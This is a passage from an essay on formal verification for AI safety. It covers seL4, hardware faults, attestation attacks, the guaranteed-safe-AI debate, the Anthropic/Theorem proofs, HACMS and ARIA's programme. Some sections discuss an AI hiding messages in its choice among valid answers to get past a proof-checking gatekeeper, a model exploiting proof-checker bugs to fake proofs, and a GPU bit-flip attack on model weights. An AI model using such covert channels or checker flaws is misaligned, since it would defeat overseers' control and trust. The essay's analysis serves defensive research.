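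The team now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. Since the set doesn't change, the old proofs mostly still hold. According to the seL4 Summit (2026) talk abstract, this removed the main cause of the breakages. In September the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the proof for the C code depends on it.

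Communication makes the problem harder. A designer may want S to send data to T but never the reverse. If they share memory, T's reads can change the cache's contents, which S can detect. Copying the data between separate areas closes this leak, but in one evaluation it added roughly 19% to 34% overhead per page of memory. The team is now working with the RISC-V design's separate cache flushes instead.

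A finished proof would still assume that the chip works correctly. The company PlanV is due to verify the new flush instruction, which would narrow that assumption for one processor design but not for the x86 and Arm chips in most servers.

### Silent errors and changed bits

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions by accident. A faulty processor sometimes gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Google engineers found a few such cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). A study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found that about 3.6 in 10,000 were faulty in this way (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023).

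Such rates are low for one processor but high for a large system. At Alibaba's rate, and if faults are independent, the chance that at least one of n processors is faulty is:

1 − (1 − 0.00036)ⁿ

This is about 30% for 1,000 processors and 97% for 10,000. These figures are for ordinary processors, and AI accelerators may have different rates. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models (2023) said silent errors could be expected to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six to silent data corruption. The count of six leaves out any errors nobody noticed.

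An error during training changes the weights, but a later proof about the finished weights still applies. An error while the network is running is more serious for a guarantee, because the result may no longer match the function in the theorem. Companies look for faulty chips by testing machines and by repeating calculations that should give identical results. A cryptographic proof of inference should also expose a wrong result, since the reply would not match the committed calculation.

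Memory can also fail, sometimes because of an attack. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot cite row-hammer attacks, which change cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, as breaking this assumption. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar carried out such an attack on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. Changing a single bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

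One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, changing one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can outweigh everything else the network calculates. A hash check run when the server loads the weights would not detect a later change.

Error-correcting memory can repair single changed bits, and Nvidia advised customers to turn it on. On the A6000 this slowed AI models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, according to the Toronto researchers. The attack targeted one type of graphics card, so it doesn't show that every AI accelerator is vulnerable.

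### Who vouches for the hardware

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust whoever made and holds the chip's secret signing key, and only the manufacturer vouches for that key. A design flaw, a leaked key or tampering with the machine can therefore produce a false certificate.

In 2025 several research groups defeated the protections of Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the machines. One of these projects, *TEE.fail*, recovered signing keys and could produce certificates that looked genuine for machines without the promised protection. It also showed that this undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

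That position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers elsewhere. It is much less reassuring when the data centre's owner is the one being inspected, for example when a regulator wants to know which model a company is running, or when governments want to check that they are all keeping an agreement.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a design for such cases, called flexHEG. Each AI accelerator would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the accelerator's use and could enforce agreed rules. The design would be open so that rival companies or countries could inspect it, and approved updates could change the rules.

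Such a system would still have a large trusted base. The enclosure has to detect or withstand tampering by someone who owns the machine and has plenty of time. The monitoring processor has to have access to everything relevant, and the factory has to build the chip that the inspectors approved. Whoever controls the update keys can change the rules. Developers could prove parts of the software correct, as the seL4 team did, but the enclosure would need testing by people trying hard to break it.

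## Whether such guarantees are worth having

No project has reduced its trusted base to nothing. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether this makes proofs about programs pointless, and the current dispute over guaranteed safe AI repeats much of that argument.

### The objections of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, taught it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody would do this, so such proofs could never earn the same confidence.

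The argument assumes that only human readers can make a proof trustworthy. Proof checkers can now verify the individual steps, but people must still judge the specification and the descriptions of machines, because no checker can. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) revives the argument for those parts. People could assume that the theorems about seL4 and CompCert weren't trivial because reviewers had examined them and other researchers had built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than reviewers can examine.

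Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. In his view, an algorithm is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how it behaves.

Fetzer was right about that, but it doesn't follow that proofs are useless. If a proof shows that assumptions A imply property P, then:

Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(A fails)

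A proof helps when it is easier to get good evidence for its assumptions than for the property it proves. For the seL4 kernel, the assumptions include the correctness of a few thousand lines of unproved code and the accuracy of a description of the processor, while the property covers everything that any program might ask the kernel to do. The current dispute is largely about how many AI safety problems are like this.

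### Models of the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson applied Fetzer's point to guaranteed safe AI, arguing that the gap between model and world is especially wide there. Biology has no complete set of rules for deriving how an AI's actions will affect people, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell made of about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

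Another of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

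Nora Ammann, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", replied in 2025 that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a machine's temperature to below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which melts at 60 degrees won't melt. It doesn't need to include the exact temperature or the position of every atom. Ammann also accepts guarantees that hold only with a stated probability or for a short time.

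One design she describes uses two controllers. An advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the system, while a simpler one stands by. Before the advanced controller acts, a check determines whether the simple one could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at once. The proof has to cover only the next couple of steps, which is much easier than predicting the system's whole future.

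This works only where there is a safe state to return to. An operator can shut down an overheating machine, but can't make people forget what a chatbot has told them. More generally, the model has to allow everything that really happens and still rule out enough for a proof to succeed. Ammann thinks this is realistic for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because language is too open. That limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the guarantees people most want.

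Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing library, doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and useful. He also thinks adding monitors to a system that had a real guarantee would be pointless. This second objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on certain conditions and the monitor checks one of them. However, it shows how misleading the word "guaranteed" can be.

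### The DNA synthesis example

Much of the dispute has been about one example. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that make DNA and provably can't make dangerous sequences. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, and said that doing so would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson read the proposal similarly.

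Omohundro answered that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list L of sequences, and the property to prove would be:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is in L

A program can check this without knowing any biology, much as the PocketFlow proof checks a tool against an approved list. Under this reading, the objection about simulating human bodies no longer applies. But the theorem would show only that the machine keeps to the list. Whether the sequences on it are safe would depend on the board's judgement, and the machine would also have to resist tampering.

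Ammann defended a more ambitious version, which would use a model of how viral proteins interact with human cells to rule out sequences that might infect people. She accepted that this version would also reject some useful gene therapies and is beyond present abilities. Dickson's objection is much stronger here, because the guarantee would need a biological model that nobody has built.

The same difference exists in software. Engineers can prove that a program resists certain attacks, because the theorem is about that program and its inputs. Proving that the program never harms any other system is much harder, because the proof would need an accurate model of every system the program could reach. For example, a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

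### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model moves the safety problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world well enough and that the verifier is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see that effort go directly into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. Writing them into a formal model lets different people inspect them, which is harder when a developer has trained a network to follow a set of principles and nobody knows exactly how the training affected it.

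A formal guarantee is worth having if its assumptions are easier to check than the original question. seL4's developers reduced most questions about the kernel to a short list of assumptions, and in 2026 an audit of the code behind those assumptions found faults that they could fix. A similar guarantee of an assistant's honesty would require a model of what its user will come to believe, which is at least as hard to check as the honesty itself. For honesty, then, Hatfield-Dodds is probably right that the effort should go elsewhere.

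But a security proof needs a list of the attacker's powers, and threat modelling is a way to produce one, so the two are not really alternatives. The WPA2 and Selfie cases show how much can go wrong if that list is incomplete.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for networks of the kind used in language models. The objection is correct but doesn't count against their proposals, which leave the large network unverified and put a "gatekeeper" between it and the world. The AI must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof passes.

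Dickson also argued that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether it describes the system they are connected to. Cryptographic proofs of inference have since partly solved this problem, because they can tie a reply to particular weights. They still take a lot of computation, and they don't help with physical machines, where somebody has to inspect the hardware or trust a tamper-resistant enclosure.

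### Proof against capable attackers

Omohundro's main argument is that any defence that works against powerful AI has to use proofs. As AI systems become more powerful, they will probably find and exploit every weakness in the systems around them, and a complex system without a proof of safety very likely has such weaknesses.

The first premise has become easier to believe as AI models have got better at finding bugs. The second is plausible for large programs, given how often testing misses serious faults. Even if both are true, they show only that we need proofs, which we may be unable to produce. Hatfield-Dodds has complained that advocates cite powerful general AI to show that guarantees matter, but simple, closed systems to show that they are feasible. The criticism is fair whenever the same argument relies on both kinds of system.

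Omohundro argues that guarantees are feasible because engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify existing ones. Chip makers do this when they follow design rules that keep a circuit's behaviour predictable. If attackers can reach a system only through its digital connections, a proof about the software may be enough, but protecting against physical attacks also requires a model of the device. The argument for redesign is convincing for a firewall or a gatekeeper, but nobody can redesign human biology or the voters an AI might mislead.

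An attacker may also be the AI that supplies the answers. A correct answer could carry a hidden message in the way the AI chose it. If a problem has N acceptable answers, and the AI may give any one of them or decline to answer, its choice can carry at most:

log₂(N + 1) bits

Ammann therefore proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. N is then 1, and the AI can convey only one bit. But most practical problems, such as writing a program, have a huge number of acceptable answers. In those cases she suggests limiting the choice, which would reduce the hidden channel without closing it.

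People would also have to use the gatekeeper. Omohundro and Tegmark hope that AI systems limited to solving formally stated problems can replace agents that pursue their own goals. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such tools would lose out to more general machine learning. They would also be easy to turn into agents, because a user could ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out and repeat. No theorem about the gatekeeper can prevent this, so the proposal depends on governments or companies agreeing to restrict other uses.

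### What proofs cost now

The labor required used to be one of the best arguments against formal verification. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on its original proof, about 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods. At 220 working days a year, the total is about half a day for each of the kernel's 8,700 verified lines of C.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling and specification, where the harder problems are. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make verification mainstream by making it much cheaper. Kleppmann argued that it wouldn't matter if models wrote nonsense, because the checker would reject any invalid proof. The claim that getting a bad proof past the checker is "virtually impossible" looks too optimistic after the Lean bugs of July and August 2026, but the forecast about cost has held up much better.

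In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests widely used software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. The project turned these existing tests into formal specifications, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Claude then had to prove statements of this form:

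for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program, given x, exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The theorems cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and hold within a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system around the program.

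| | seL4 (2009) | Anthropic and Theorem (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | One kernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Property | The C code does what its specification requires | The compiled program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines in Isabelle/HOL | About 180 million lines in Rocq |
| Who wrote it | People, over about 20 person-years | Claude |
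| Compiler | Trusted in the original proof | Not trusted, because the proof is about the compiled code |

A fuzzer could never cover so many inputs. The 16 fuzzers that Gopinathan's agent ran on lean-zip completed about 106 million executions, whereas four bytes alone can take more than 4 billion values. OpenNET reports that the work also led Claude to find and prepare fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In some cases Claude had to fix a library before proving anything about it.

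Still, the project achieved much less than 123 seL4 proofs would, because exiting without a crash is a much weaker property than doing what a specification requires. A compression library could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy it. The theorems also cover only the parts of a library that the tests use, in single-threaded programs, so an application that calls the library differently could still crash it. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its compression format.

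Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, where the compiled code is different. They benefit from the bug fixes, but the theorems don't directly apply. This gap may narrow. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering the complete behaviour of a Linux process running an x86 program of a common kind. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

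Keles welcomes proofs about compiled code because they remove the compiler and the description of the programming language from the trusted base. The descriptions of the processor and of Linux remain and need checking. Rocq needs checking too, because in March Stérin found seven proofs of a falsehood in it, with the help of an earlier Claude model. No person will read 180 million lines to see whether Claude exploited a bug in Rocq. The hundreds of bugs Claude reported in the code are some reassurance, since a model that routinely faked its proofs would not have needed to fix the code first.

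Specifications are now the scarce resource, as Dickson expected. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe experts still have to write specifications, but the Anthropic project supports their view. Claude could work on so many libraries partly because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for all of them.

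### The HACMS helicopter

There is less evidence that verification stops real attackers than that it finds bugs. The best-known test comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a 2010s programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start of the programme, a red team (a group of friendly attackers) could take over the helicopter's computers without much trouble.

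Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, which kept its programs in separate compartments. In 2015 the red team got six weeks and full control of the compartment that ran the camera. They couldn't break out of it or interfere with the rest of the system. Ammann cites the programme in *Safeguarded AI* as showing that verified components can withstand sustained attack on real vehicles.

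The result is impressive because the attackers started inside the machine, where little besides the kernel's isolation could stop them. It also shows that a team can rebuild an existing vehicle around a small verified core without verifying everything on board.

The failed attack on the helicopter is weaker evidence of how much the proofs themselves contributed. The engineers both divided the system into compartments and used a verified kernel, and there was no second helicopter with the same compartments and an unverified kernel for comparison. A failed attack also can't show that no successful attack exists. The cache fault that seL4's developers fixed in July 2026 had gone unnoticed through years of testing and use. The attackers were also people working before AI models could search code for bugs.

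HACMS tested whether attackers could take over the helicopter through its software, not whether the helicopter would fly safely, and it had no AI system whose judgement anyone needed to trust. So it supports Omohundro on securing computers against capable attackers, but it doesn't address Dickson's objection about the physical world.

### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, has moved towards the kind of work that HACMS did. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of risky research, runs the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan of May 2026 that the original plan of early 2024 aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that such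 AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

ARIA gave up parts of this plan in stages. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the programme and put the money into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. First-round projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could continue. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

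According to ARIA's mid-2026 web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also changed because its original plan had wrongly assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

The change only partly supports the critics. ARIA doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved impossible, and the programme still funds research on it. Its theorists want a common language for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. The change does support Hatfield-Dodds on competition, since developers released powerful AI without waiting for gatekeepers. In the revised plan, Ammann also accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme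 therefore develops ways for people to inspect them.

By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. This target is modest compared with the original plan, but practical. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, because verifying them is a lower-risk investment than verifying larger ones. It recommends doing so only with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May Ammann had not yet decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
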